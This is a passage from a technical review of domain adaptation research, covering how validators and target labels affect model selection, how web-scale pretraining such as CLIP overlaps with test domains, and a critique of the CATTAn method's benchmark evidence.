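Musgrave and colleagues then used validators to choose the algorithm, settings and checkpoint together on all six Office-31 tasks and four from OfficeHome. In one version of the test, they first discarded models whose source accuracy was less than 98% of the source-only model's. The table shows average target accuracy in per cent, calculated from their results for each task.

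| Rule for choosing | Office-31, all models | Office-31, filtered | OfficeHome, all models | OfficeHome, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M from the transfer score | 77.7 | 77.8 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| DEV | 3.2 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 56.7 |
| SND | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Target labels | about 90 | – | about 68 | – |

A model that gives the same answer to every picture has a class-average accuracy of 3.2% with 31 classes and 1.5% with 65. SND therefore selected collapsed models on all ten tasks. The filter didn't remove them because they were accurate on the source. Even with the best validator, accuracy dropped by about 10 points, more than the difference between DANN and the leading methods. The models it selected were also slightly worse than the source-only model, which scored about 81% and 60% on these tasks, though those scores were measured on different images from the same domains.

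Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran a similar test for domain generalisation, where methods train without any target data. They compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, including OfficeHome and DomainNet, with 20 random settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The baseline was ordinary training on the pooled source domains.

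The table gives accuracy in per cent under three ways of choosing settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used target labels, they checked each setting against the labels only once, at the end of training.

| Rule for choosing | Ordinary training, seven datasets | Best algorithm, seven datasets | Ordinary training, OfficeHome | Ordinary training, DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out source images | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 41.2 |
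| Each source domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 40.8 |
| Target labels | 68.9 | 69.4 | 67.1 | 41.6 |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any rule. The choice of rule hardly mattered for ordinary training on OfficeHome and DomainNet. It mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is a misleading clue to their class. A method called invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training there by 11.7 points when settings were chosen using target labels, but was 0.2 points worse when they were chosen using held-out source images.

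The two studies support different conclusions about the methods themselves. With the right settings, the best adaptation methods beat the source-only model by about 7 points, while the generalisation methods had almost no advantage. Both studies show that a method's score depends on how its settings are chosen, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete.

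### Validators from 2022 to 2026

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) extended the comparison to a million checkpoints and added DomainNet-126. One of its new validators, ClassAMI, clusters the features and measures how well the clusters match the model's predicted classes. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of DANN and MCC, each with the validator that suited it best. The averages are calculated from the paper's results by task.

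| Benchmark | Source-only | DANN, target labels | DANN, source accuracy | MCC, target labels | MCC, ClassAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| OfficeHome | 63.0 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| DomainNet-126 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |

When settings were chosen without target labels, DANN lost nearly all of its gain on OfficeHome and all of it on DomainNet-126, where choosing by source accuracy meant keeping the unadapted model. MCC kept most of its gain on both. Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because Musgrave and colleagues used target labels from the same benchmarks to find the best validator for each method.

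*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou et al., 2024) measured how validator scores correlate with target accuracy, mainly for older methods that don't train a deep network. Circular validation did best, with a correlation of 0.71. It adapts a model from source to target, uses the predicted target labels to adapt back to the source, and checks the result against the true source labels. The correlation was 0.56 for importance weighting and at most 0.06 for SND, DEV and entropy.

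These correlations mix easy and hard datasets, so they don't directly measure how well a validator ranks settings on a single task. In the 2021 study, DEV's scores looked almost unrelated to accuracy when all tasks were combined, but their correlation with accuracy within tasks averaged 0.40.

Lalou and colleagues also tested seven deep methods with label-free selection. MCC again did best on both Office-31 (83%, compared with 77% without adaptation) and OfficeHome (66%, compared with 58%). Three of the seven methods scored below the unadapted model on OfficeHome. These scores are also slightly inflated, because each method's validator was chosen using target accuracy.

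The problem remains unsolved. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, compared 13 validators on brain scans and chest X-rays. Checkpoints selected with the best validator, a version of DEV with normalised weights, averaged 81.5% accuracy, while the best available checkpoints averaged 90.8%. The transfer score was not among the top five validators.

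Xiong and colleagues did better by combining validators. Each validator selects one checkpoint from every adaptation method, and averaging the selected checkpoints' predictions gives provisional labels. The user then keeps the checkpoint that agrees most with those labels. This raised accuracy to 84.5%, closing about a third of the gap. But this procedure can't detect a mistake that most candidates share, such as the near-total failure of some methods to recognise cabinets in PointDA-10.

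### Tuning a model that adapts in use

Cygert and colleagues tested seven test-time methods on five datasets with batches of ten images. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four of these methods on ImageNet-C under different ways of choosing their settings. The unadapted model scored 18.0%.

| Method | Source accuracy | Lowest entropy | Best settings on CIFAR-100-C | 100 target labels | Median setting | All target labels |
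|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 28.0 | 1.5 | 31.1 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 31.4 |
| EATA | 28.9 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 32.3 | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 18.9 | 33.3 |
| MEMO | 24.2 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 25.0 |

EATA performs best when settings are chosen using all the target labels, but AdaContrast, which trains a model to give altered copies of an image similar features, does better when settings are chosen by source accuracy. EATA has more settings to tune, so labels can help it more, but a wrong choice can also do more damage. MEMO, which resets the model after every image, varies least in performance with how its settings are chosen.

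Good settings can also stop working when the test stream gets longer. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test data ten times and ran TENT on it with settings chosen on ImageNet-C. TENT's accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 60.4% for the best settings.

### The case for tuning as usual

Researchers who tune on target labels often use one setting for every task in a benchmark. This is better than tuning each task separately, because chance errors partly cancel across tasks. But the researchers still have the advantage of knowing which setting works best. If method A in the invented example needed setting 3 on every task, its researchers would find that out only from the labels.

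Another defence is that a method's accuracy hardly changes with its settings. The medians in the table give a rough test, since a user who chooses blindly will do worse than the median about half the time. The best setting beats the median by only 2.5 points for TENT and 0.8 for MEMO, so the defence is reasonable for them. For EATA and AdaContrast the differences are 17.2 and 14.4 points. These figures depend on which settings were tried, and the learning rates alone varied 64-fold. A sensitivity test is therefore more convincing if researchers fix the range of settings before seeing any target accuracy.

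It may also be realistic to assume a few target labels, since many users could label 100 images in an afternoon. Cygert and colleagues found that settings chosen with 100 labels usually gave an accuracy within a point of the best setting's, although EATA on ImageNet-C lost 3.7 points. A sample of 100 is too small for a precise estimate of accuracy, but a collapsed model is easy to detect with it.

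Musgrave and colleagues objected in 2021 that anyone with target labels should train on them, which would make the problem semi-supervised. The objection is strong when there are several labels per class. On DomainNet-126, 100 labels are fewer than one per class, so they may be more useful for rejecting bad settings than for training. This argument supports choosing settings with a small, declared set of labels, but most of the code in the 2021 audit used all the target labels.

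### Do settings carry over between benchmarks?

One way to avoid using the target's labels is to tune a method on another labelled benchmark and keep those settings. Cygert and colleagues tried this with six methods, tuning on ImageNet-C and testing on DomainNet-126. Each method scored at most 1.8 points lower with the ImageNet-C settings than with its best settings. But only AdaContrast, at 55.7%, beat the unadapted model's accuracy of 54.7%. The other five scored below the unadapted model even with their best settings.

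Settings can also fail to transfer between much more similar benchmarks. CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C have the same 15 types of corruption, but EATA's best settings on CIFAR-100-C gave 14.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, which is worse than no adaptation. The two tests used different images, classes and networks.

Some individual settings do carry over between datasets. MCC has a temperature that controls how much it softens its predictions, and its developers found that 3 worked best on Office-31's Amazon→Webcam task. Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that 3 was also the best of five values on VisDA-17, where raising the temperature to 9 cut accuracy from 76.5% to 56.1%.

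Training length is harder to transfer because a pass over a small dataset has few steps. In their 2022 study, Musgrave and colleagues trained for 2,000 passes over the data when DSLR or Webcam was the target, 200 for Amazon and OfficeHome, and 40 for DomainNet-126.

Settings that depend on class sizes are also unlikely to suit all five benchmarks. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, tested a source-free method called NRC on Office-31, OfficeHome and PointDA-10. NRC trains a model to give neighbouring target examples the same label. A picture of a ruler in DSLR has at most six neighbours from its own class, while a chair in ScanNet has more than 2,000. Like SHOT, NRC encourages the model to use all classes equally, which suits OfficeHome better than ScanNet.

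## Pretraining and whether a test domain is still new

A source-only model has usually trained on far more than its source domain. Most of the source-only models described so far started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the best recent adaptation methods also use CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. If that pretraining included blurred photographs or clip art, the model has already trained on images like those in a blurred or clip-art target domain, even if the labelled source data contains none.

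### New relative to which training set

Test data are *out of distribution* if the process that produced the training data would rarely or never have produced them. Whether data are out of distribution therefore depends on the training set. ImageNet-C is out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but may not be for one trained on images from the web. The answer also depends on which property of the data is considered, since a picture can show a familiar object in an unfamiliar style.

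An ImageNet backbone has already been trained on many of the object classes in Office-31, including backpack, bookcase, desktop computer, laptop, mouse, printer and projector. ImageNet has more than 1,000 labelled photographs of a typical class, while Office-31's Amazon domain has about 90. Many ImageNet photographs also show the object in an ordinary room, so a ResNet-50 adapted from Amazon to Webcam has already trained on labelled photographs of laptops on desks.

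ImageNet has far fewer images in other styles than it has photographs. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that at least 0.4% of its training images are renditions, such as drawings and paintings. DomainNet's Sketch and Clipart domains are therefore still a reasonable test of new styles for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. DomainNet also has classes that ImageNet lacks, including paper clip and the Great Wall of China.

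Web collections contain far more drawings than ImageNet. LAION-400M is a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. In a version with near-duplicates removed, which has about 200 million images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 7.9% were renditions. That is about 16 million pictures, or 12 times the number of images in ImageNet's whole training set. This percentage and the one for ImageNet are low estimates, because they count only images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence. With ordinary thresholds, the shares are 1.2% for ImageNet and 13.9% for the web images.

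A large enough image collection also includes most everyday corruptions without anyone adding them, because people upload photographs taken in fog or with a shaking hand, and websites compress them as JPEGs. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers use copies of CLIP trained on LAION to study the overlap between training and test images.

### LAION-C and its six artificial distortions

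Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C*, an alternative to ImageNet-C for models trained on web data. Its distortions are so artificial that they should be rare even in that data. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, because people can't reliably choose among hundreds of names. They then took 273 validation images for each broad class and applied each of six distortions at five intensities, which gives about 131,000 images.

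The table describes the distortions. The accuracies, in per cent, are for one large vision transformer pretrained on LAION, before and after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on training images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Effect on the image | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
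| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as bent vertical strokes | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts horizontal strips and colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping figures | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images on top | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, from small ResNets to large transformers. They give three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is closer to the LAION data than LAION-C is. The simplest is that they easily found LAION images with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage by searching for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. This shows that LAION contains such images, but not how common they are.

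On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even at high severity, and the better models had similar scores. On LAION-C, accuracy fell faster as severity increased, and the models differed more. Among nine models pretrained on a larger LAION collection, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 on other well-known robustness tests.

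The last measure compares features directly, without using accuracy. The Fréchet inception distance summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its features and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The distance between two image sets is zero when their features have the same means and covariances. With features from a CLIP-trained network, the distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

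### Difficulty without novelty

A test can be hard without being new. If a sticker covers a bird's head and body, a model may fail however many stickers it has trained on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a new test can also be easy, if the model generalises well.

Low accuracy on LAION-C is partly a result of its design, which further weakens the accuracy comparison. LAION-C drew its distortions from a larger pool, choosing challenging ones after current models coped well with the simpler ones. It then set the top intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

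The fine-tuning results help separate the two explanations. After training on stickers, the model still misclassified 32.6% of the stickered images, so unfamiliarity can't have caused all of its original errors. Training on vertical lines left only 6.4 points of error, which suggests that unfamiliarity was the main problem there. The separation is imperfect because, as Li and colleagues note, a fine-tuned model may learn cues that work only for these distortions.

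The feature distance is not affected by how difficult the images are, but it only compares whole collections. A network can learn from rare examples, as Mintun and colleagues found when they mixed a little impulse noise into training images. A distance of 70 shows that LAION-C looks unlike typical LAION images, but LAION could still contain some similar ones, since photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web. Together, the search and the feature distance still make a good case that ImageNet-C is less novel than LAION-C for a web-trained model, and the accuracy comparison adds little to that case.

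This fits the finding that re-estimating normalisation statistics no longer helped on ImageNet-C once a network had pretrained on billions of Instagram pictures.

Web-trained models may nevertheless have become better at distortions that really are new. Li and colleagues had 19 people classify LAION-C images in 11,400 trials. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people did better than every model when the lines were at their strongest setting. The best models were far ahead on the other three distortions.

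The comparison somewhat favours the models because it takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people in each condition. People and models also made different mistakes. Agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means the errors coincide no more than chance would predict and 1 means they coincide completely. The models may use cues that people ignore, such as the background, but they had probably never trained on these distortions.

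### Near-copies and shared styles

Researchers have tested the effect of overlap on drawings and paintings by removing images from the training set. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first searched for near-duplicates of test images. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of ImageNet's classes, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

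They then removed more than the duplicates. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, measured by CLIP's features, and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would be expected to score about 14%, so the deleted images explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

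That procedure left many other sketches in the dataset. For a test sketch of a dog, it deleted similar sketches of dogs but could keep sketches of cats and horses. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a dataset pruned this way for six test sets. They distinguish *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies of test images, from *domain contamination*, where the data contain other images in the same style.

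To test for domain contamination, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on about 57 million images, varying the share of renditions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five sets of photographs, including DomainNet's Real domain, and seven sets of renditions, including DomainNet's other five domains.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
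| Random web sample | 37.6 | 40.7 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The gap was larger after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, with accuracy on renditions at 17.8% without renditions in training and 39.6% with them. They did not control which objects appeared in each training set, but a shortage of common objects probably doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy on photographs was stable.

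The two studies are compatible because CLIP can do without near-copies of a test sketch and still benefit greatly from sketches of other things. The 2024 paper's result shows that a large part of CLIP's accuracy on DomainNet's drawn domains depends on having trained on drawings. Its conclusion that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles is too strong for its scores, since 22.0% is well above guessing on sets with hundreds of classes.

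The overlap also matters for unsupervised adaptation, which forbids target labels. Many drawings in LAION have captions that name what they show. A method that uses CLIP to classify clip art receives no labels for the benchmark's images, but it benefits from captions that act much like labels for other images of the same kind.

### Backbones on OfficeHome before CLIP

The choice of backbone could matter more than the choice of adaptation method, even when all the backbones were trained on ImageNet. In *Impact of ImageNet Model Selection on Domain Adaptation*, Zhang and Davison (2020) tried 12 methods, including two ordinary classifiers with no adaptation, on fixed features from each of 16 ImageNet networks. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet generally gave better results on the target domains, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.95.

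The next table shows average accuracy (%) for the two of the 16 networks with the lowest and highest ImageNet accuracy. MDA is an adaptation method that aligns source and target features.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Support vector machine, no adaptation | MDA | Gain from MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | SqueezeNet | 38.4 | 44.4 | 6.0 |
| OfficeHome | NASNet-Large | 66.6 | 73.3 | 6.7 |
| Office-31 | SqueezeNet | 59.1 | 70.2 | 11.1 |
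| Office-31 | NASNet-Large | 84.3 | 88.0 | 3.7 |

On OfficeHome, changing the backbone added 28 points without any adaptation, more than four times what MDA added to either network. The unadapted classifier on NASNet-Large features scored 66.6%, so a ranking by final accuracy would place it above CDAN-M, a 2018 adversarial adaptation method that used a ResNet-50 and is listed at 62.8%.

Adaptation could still help with a strong backbone. MDA's gain on OfficeHome was about the same with both networks, while on Office-31 it shrank by two thirds, partly because there was less room for improvement. But with NASNet-Large features on OfficeHome, five of the ten adaptation methods scored below the unadapted support vector machine. These 2020 results used fixed features, and methods that retrain the backbone could behave differently, but the controlled comparison by Kalluri and colleagues in 2024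 also found smaller gains with more advanced networks.

### What CLIP adds to source-free adaptation

Since then, source-free methods have begun to use CLIP as a second source of predictions. CLIP can classify images without task-specific training (*zero-shot* classification) by comparing an image with short texts such as "a photo of a fork" and picking the closest match. DIFO, from 2024, uses these predictions to train a smaller target model. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced DIFO's successor, DIFO++, which does the same.

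DIFO++ alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adjusts only the text prompts, so that CLIP's predictions and the target model's become more informative about each other. In the second, it trains the target model, a ResNet-50 that starts from the source model. It concentrates on images whose predictions have become unusually uncertain and gives them the pseudo-label

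p̄ = τ · p_target + (1 − τ) · p_CLIP,

where the weight τ is random and follows an exponential distribution with parameter 10. If that parameter is the distribution's rate, as is conventional, τ averages 0.1 and CLIP supplies about 90% of a typical pseudo-label. After training, the user needs only the ResNet-50.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The zero-shot scores are calculated from the margins Tang and colleagues report for DIFO++ over CLIP.

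| Method | Office-31 | OfficeHome | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only ResNet-50 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 54.7 |
| SHOT, without CLIP | 88.6 | 71.9 | 68.1 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.8 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| SHOT with CLIP's image encoder | 90.4 | 79.5 | 76.6 |
| DIFO | 92.5 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| DIFO++ | 92.8 | 84.5 | 81.9 |

On OfficeHome, DIFO++ gains 25.3 points over the source-only model. The share of this gain credited to CLIP's pretraining depends on whether CLIP or adaptation is counted first. Zero-shot CLIP, which doesn't use the source model or train on the target images, beats the source-only model by 16.9 points, or two thirds of the gain. SHOT gains 12.7 points without CLIP, so counting adaptation first leaves 12.6 points, or half the gain, for CLIP and the newer method together. The two contributions overlap because CLIP and adaptation correct many of the same mistakes.

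By the same calculations, CLIP accounts for between 51% and 79% of the gain on DomainNet-126. SHOT scores 8.5 points higher there with CLIP's image encoder, but that result is only 0.3 points better than zero-shot CLIP. Measured against the source-only ResNet-50, the same result would be a gain of 21.9 points.

On Office-31, by contrast, zero-shot CLIP is barely better than the source-only model, and most of the gain of DIFO++ comes from adaptation. CLIP still seems to help on the two tasks whose target is Amazon's product pictures, where DIFO++ scores about 83% and methods without CLIP tend to stop near 77%. Label errors therefore can't fully explain why those methods stop there. Shops publish huge numbers of captioned product pictures, so CLIP may have trained on many similar images.

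Tang and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of the source model and CLIP, with no further training. This improved on CLIP alone by up to 7.2 points on these three benchmarks. No weighting they tried matched DIFO++, which is good evidence that DIFO++'s training contributes something beyond combining the two models.

The version of CLIP matters as well. Yu and colleagues report results for several methods in two variants, which apparently use a ResNet and a vision transformer as CLIP's image encoder. On OfficeHome, the transformer raised DIFO from 79.4% to 83.1%, their own method EXCL from 82.0% to 84.8%, and ProDe, a method that tries to correct CLIP's errors, from 81.1% to 84.5%. With the transformer, the three methods differ by at most 1.7 points, less than the 2.8 to 3.7 points each gained from changing the encoder.

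### Two views of the right baseline

People who deploy image classifiers can download CLIP and similar models, and many will start from one. One argument for allowing these models in benchmarks is that excluding them would impose a restriction that no user faces. A method that fixes only the faults of an old ResNet-50 has little practical value, however large its gain. It is also unclear which pretraining to exclude, since researchers have long accepted ImageNet pretraining for Office-31 even though the two datasets share objects.

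This argument is sound when the question is which system to use, but the baseline should be higher. It should be the best result available without adaptation, including zero-shot CLIP and a simple average of CLIP and the source model. Against that baseline, DIFO++ gains at most 8.4 points on OfficeHome, not 25.3.

A source-only model built from CLIP can also be too weak a baseline, because ordinary fine-tuning on source images can lower CLIP's accuracy on other domains. An adaptation method could then appear to have overcome a domain shift when it had only recovered the accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

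On the opposing view, a benchmark should test whether a method can cope with a kind of image that nobody prepared it for. If a method does well on clip art because its backbone saw clip art from the web during pretraining, a user with pictures from an unusual factory sensor has little reason to trust that result. The source-only and adapted models should therefore share a backbone whose pretraining leaves out the target style. For tests on drawings, this could be a backbone trained on the LAION subset of natural images. For corruptions, ImageNet-C still works with a backbone trained only on ImageNet, but a web-trained backbone needs a test such as LAION-C.

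Teterwak and colleagues propose keeping the strong backbone and dividing the target images instead. They measure how well CLIP's image features match its text features for the correct class name, then report results separately for well-matched and poorly matched images. Across five domain generalisation datasets, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and could be almost zero on the worst-matched.

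The division helps find where a method still needs to improve, but it doesn't show what CLIP trained on. Zero-shot CLIP classifies by the same kind of match, so its low accuracy on poorly matched images partly results from how the images were divided. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about how a good match arose. A poor match could come from an unfamiliar style, an ambiguous drawing or a wrong label.

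### Point clouds

CLIPoint3D applies CLIP to PointDA-10 using depth maps, but overlap with web pictures appears to matter much less there. On scanned furniture, CLIPoint3D still performed worse than older methods that did not use CLIP. Depth maps of incomplete chairs are probably rare on the web.

The risk is greater with networks pretrained on 3D shapes. ShapeNet is a common pretraining set for these networks and also the source of one of PointDA-10's three domains. A backbone pretrained on it would already have trained on shapes from the target domain in ModelNet→ShapeNet, possibly including the test objects. This overlap is easier to check than CLIP's overlap with DomainNet, because ShapeNet is public and far smaller than LAION, and its shapes have identifiers that researchers can match against the test set.

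## From five scores to the claim that a method generalises

Researchers who test a method on several benchmarks usually want to show that it will also work on shifts they did not test. The argument has three premises:

1. The benchmarks contain different kinds of shift.
2. The gain on each benchmark comes from the method.
3. The shifts in the benchmarks represent those that models meet in use.

A method that improves accuracy on all five benchmarks probably generalises if three conditions hold. The benchmarks must differ enough that five successes are stronger evidence than one. The gains must come from the method itself, not from a better backbone or a badly tuned baseline. The shifts met in use must also be similar in kind to those in the benchmarks, because otherwise even a genuine gain may not carry over.

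The paper by Thopalli and colleagues is a good test case because they ran their method, CATTAn, on all five benchmarks and took the results as evidence that it works across network types and kinds of data.

### How CATTAn aligns two domains

The features of a domain vary much more in some directions than in others. Before the source data become unavailable, CATTAn uses principal component analysis to find the d directions in which the source features vary most. These directions form the columns of a matrix W_s, which CATTAn keeps alongside the model. During adaptation, the same analysis of the target features gives a matrix W_t. CATTAn then looks for a matrix Φ that turns the target directions into the source directions, by minimising

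‖W_t Φ − W_s‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries. The columns of W_t are perpendicular and have length one, so the best solution is Φ = W_tᵀ W_s. A target feature vector z then becomes

ẑ = z W_t Φ W_sᵀ,

and goes to the frozen classifier. With this starting value of Φ, the formula projects z onto the main target directions and then onto the main source directions. That removes variation in directions the source features hardly used, but it can't undo a rotation within the directions that both domains share. Further training has to do that.

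The training adjusts Φ and the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers to lower the distance above and two other losses. The first, a class-balance loss, encourages varied predictions, as SHOT's objective does. The second, a likelihood-ratio loss, replaces TENT's entropy. It is −log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class. Entropy hardly changes once a model is confident. With two classes, it falls by only 0.05 when p rises from 99% to 99.9%, while the likelihood-ratio loss falls by 2.3, so confident examples keep influencing the training.

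The main baseline is TENT+, which is TENT with the same class-balance loss. The table shows CATTAn's lead over it in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks averaged | Backbone | CATTAn's lead over TENT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 15 | ResNet-50 | 7.8 |
| OfficeHome | 12 | ResNet-50 | 2.3 |
| Office-31 | 6 | ResNet-50 | 1.8 |
| PointDA-10 | 6 | PointNet | 2.8 |
| DomainNet | 30 | Frozen vision transformer | about 1 |

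These results date from 2022, and the scores behind them are no longer competitive, but the pattern across the benchmarks is still useful. CATTAn averaged 41.6% on ImageNet-C, while *DOME* (2026) reports 66.7% for its own method and 66.4% and 66.3% for two rivals. Differences in backbone may explain much of that rise.

### How different the five shifts are

The five datasets are better counted as three kinds of shift: damage to the image, a change of camera or picture style, and a change in the source of a 3D shape. Office-31, OfficeHome and DomainNet all belong to the second kind. Office-31's Amazon domain and OfficeHome's Product domain both consist of pictures from amazon.com, and OfficeHome and DomainNet both mix photographs with clip art and other artwork. Winning on all five datasets is therefore weaker evidence that a method generalises than five independent wins would be. If two methods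 were equally good and each test were an independent coin toss, a given method would win five tests with a probability of 1 in 32, but three with a probability of 1 in 8.

The three kinds do differ, as results for a rival method called IP show. IP places small trainable layers in front of the network to correct the image itself. In Thopalli and colleagues' tests, it beat TENT+ by 5.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 0.06 points on each of OfficeHome and Office-31. A few layers can learn to offset noise or poor contrast, but they can't turn a drawing of a fork into a photograph. A researcher who tested IP only on ImageNet-C would have greatly overestimated how well it handles changes in picture style.

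Results also vary by corruption type within ImageNet-C. *Dance Across Shifts* (2026) compares methods that clean each image with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. These methods do well on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise but struggle on a wider range of corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) finds that three adaptation methods gain 26 to 28 points on noise but only about 5 on weather. Each method lowers accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, most of which involve weather.

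Benchmarks also differ in ways unrelated to the kind of shift. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) ran 13 methods and some variants under common rules in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. AdaContrast came first on CIFAR-10-C and thirteenth on ImageNet-C, although both tests use the same 15 corruptions. CIFAR-10-C has 10 classes and ImageNet-C has 1,000, and the unadapted models have an accuracy of 56.5% on the first and 18.2% on the second. So when a ranking changes between ImageNet-C and OfficeHome, the cause could be the number of classes, the starting accuracy, or the change from corruptions to picture styles.

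Yu and colleagues also found that re-estimating normalisation statistics worked well on corrupted images but less well on OfficeHome and DomainNet-126, which fits the IP result. With ten passes over the data, online methods matched slower source-free methods on corruptions but still did worse on the two style benchmarks.

### Whether the gains come from the method

CATTAn differs from TENT+ by adding the alignment and using the likelihood-ratio loss. IP also uses that loss, so CATTAn's lead over IP is a better guide to the effect of the alignment. That lead is 2.1 points on ImageNet-C, 2.2 on OfficeHome and 1.7 on Office-31. By this measure, the alignment accounts for much less than the 7.8 points on ImageNet-C, but its benefit is similar across the three datasets. The estimate is rough because IP's extra layers also help on ImageNet-C. We can't make the same estimate for PointDA-10 because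 its results don't include IP.

Thopalli and colleagues repeated the comparison on OfficeHome using a source model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. CATTAn averaged 69.3% and TENT+ 66.1%. This further supports the alignment, because CATTAn's advantage doesn't depend on starting from an ordinary ResNet-50.

The comparison with SHOT is less convincing. SHOT normally retrains the whole feature extractor, but Thopalli and colleagues let every method change only the normalisation layers, except that IP and CATTAn could also change their extra layers. With this restriction, SHOT averaged 64.8% on OfficeHome and 82.1% on Office-31. In the 2021 comparison by Yang and colleagues, it averaged 71.8% and 88.6%. CATTAn's scores of 67.7% and 85.1% fall between these results. Restricting every method in the same way helps to isolate the effect of the training objective, but it doesn't show that CATTAn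 beats SHOT as people normally use it.

TENT's low score on ImageNet-C raises a similar doubt. Thopalli and colleagues got 33.5% with five passes, while Yu and colleagues got 43.8% with one pass and 44.9% with ten, both higher than CATTAn's 41.6%. Since extra passes raised the score in Yu and colleagues' tests, using five probably doesn't explain the 33.5%. The learning rate or another setting is a more likely cause.

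The DomainNet test changed the network as well as the data. Its backbone was a vision transformer trained first to reconstruct hidden parts of images and then on ImageNet labels. Thopalli and colleagues froze it and trained a small classifier on its features. Adaptation could change only the alignment matrix and the classifier's normalisation, whereas on the other benchmarks it could change normalisation layers throughout the network. The small gain, which the paper gives as 1.1 points in one place and "almost 1%" in another, could therefore reflect the dataset, the stronger features or the small part of the network left to adapt.

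The columns of the Office-31 results are mislabelled with OfficeHome tasks, such as Art→Clipart, which don't exist in Office-31. A reader can work out most of the correct tasks from the scores. In the first column, CATTAn's 85.54% is 426 out of 498, the size of the DSLR domain. The other columns fit alphabetical order: Amazon→DSLR, Amazon→Webcam, DSLR→Amazon, DSLR→Webcam, Webcam→Amazon and Webcam→DSLR.

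The paper describes its scores as averages of three runs with different seeds. The average number of correctly classified images would then often be fractional, but every score with DSLR or Webcam as the target corresponds to a whole number of images. It is unclear whether these scores come from single runs or the three runs gave identical results.

### What the averages hide

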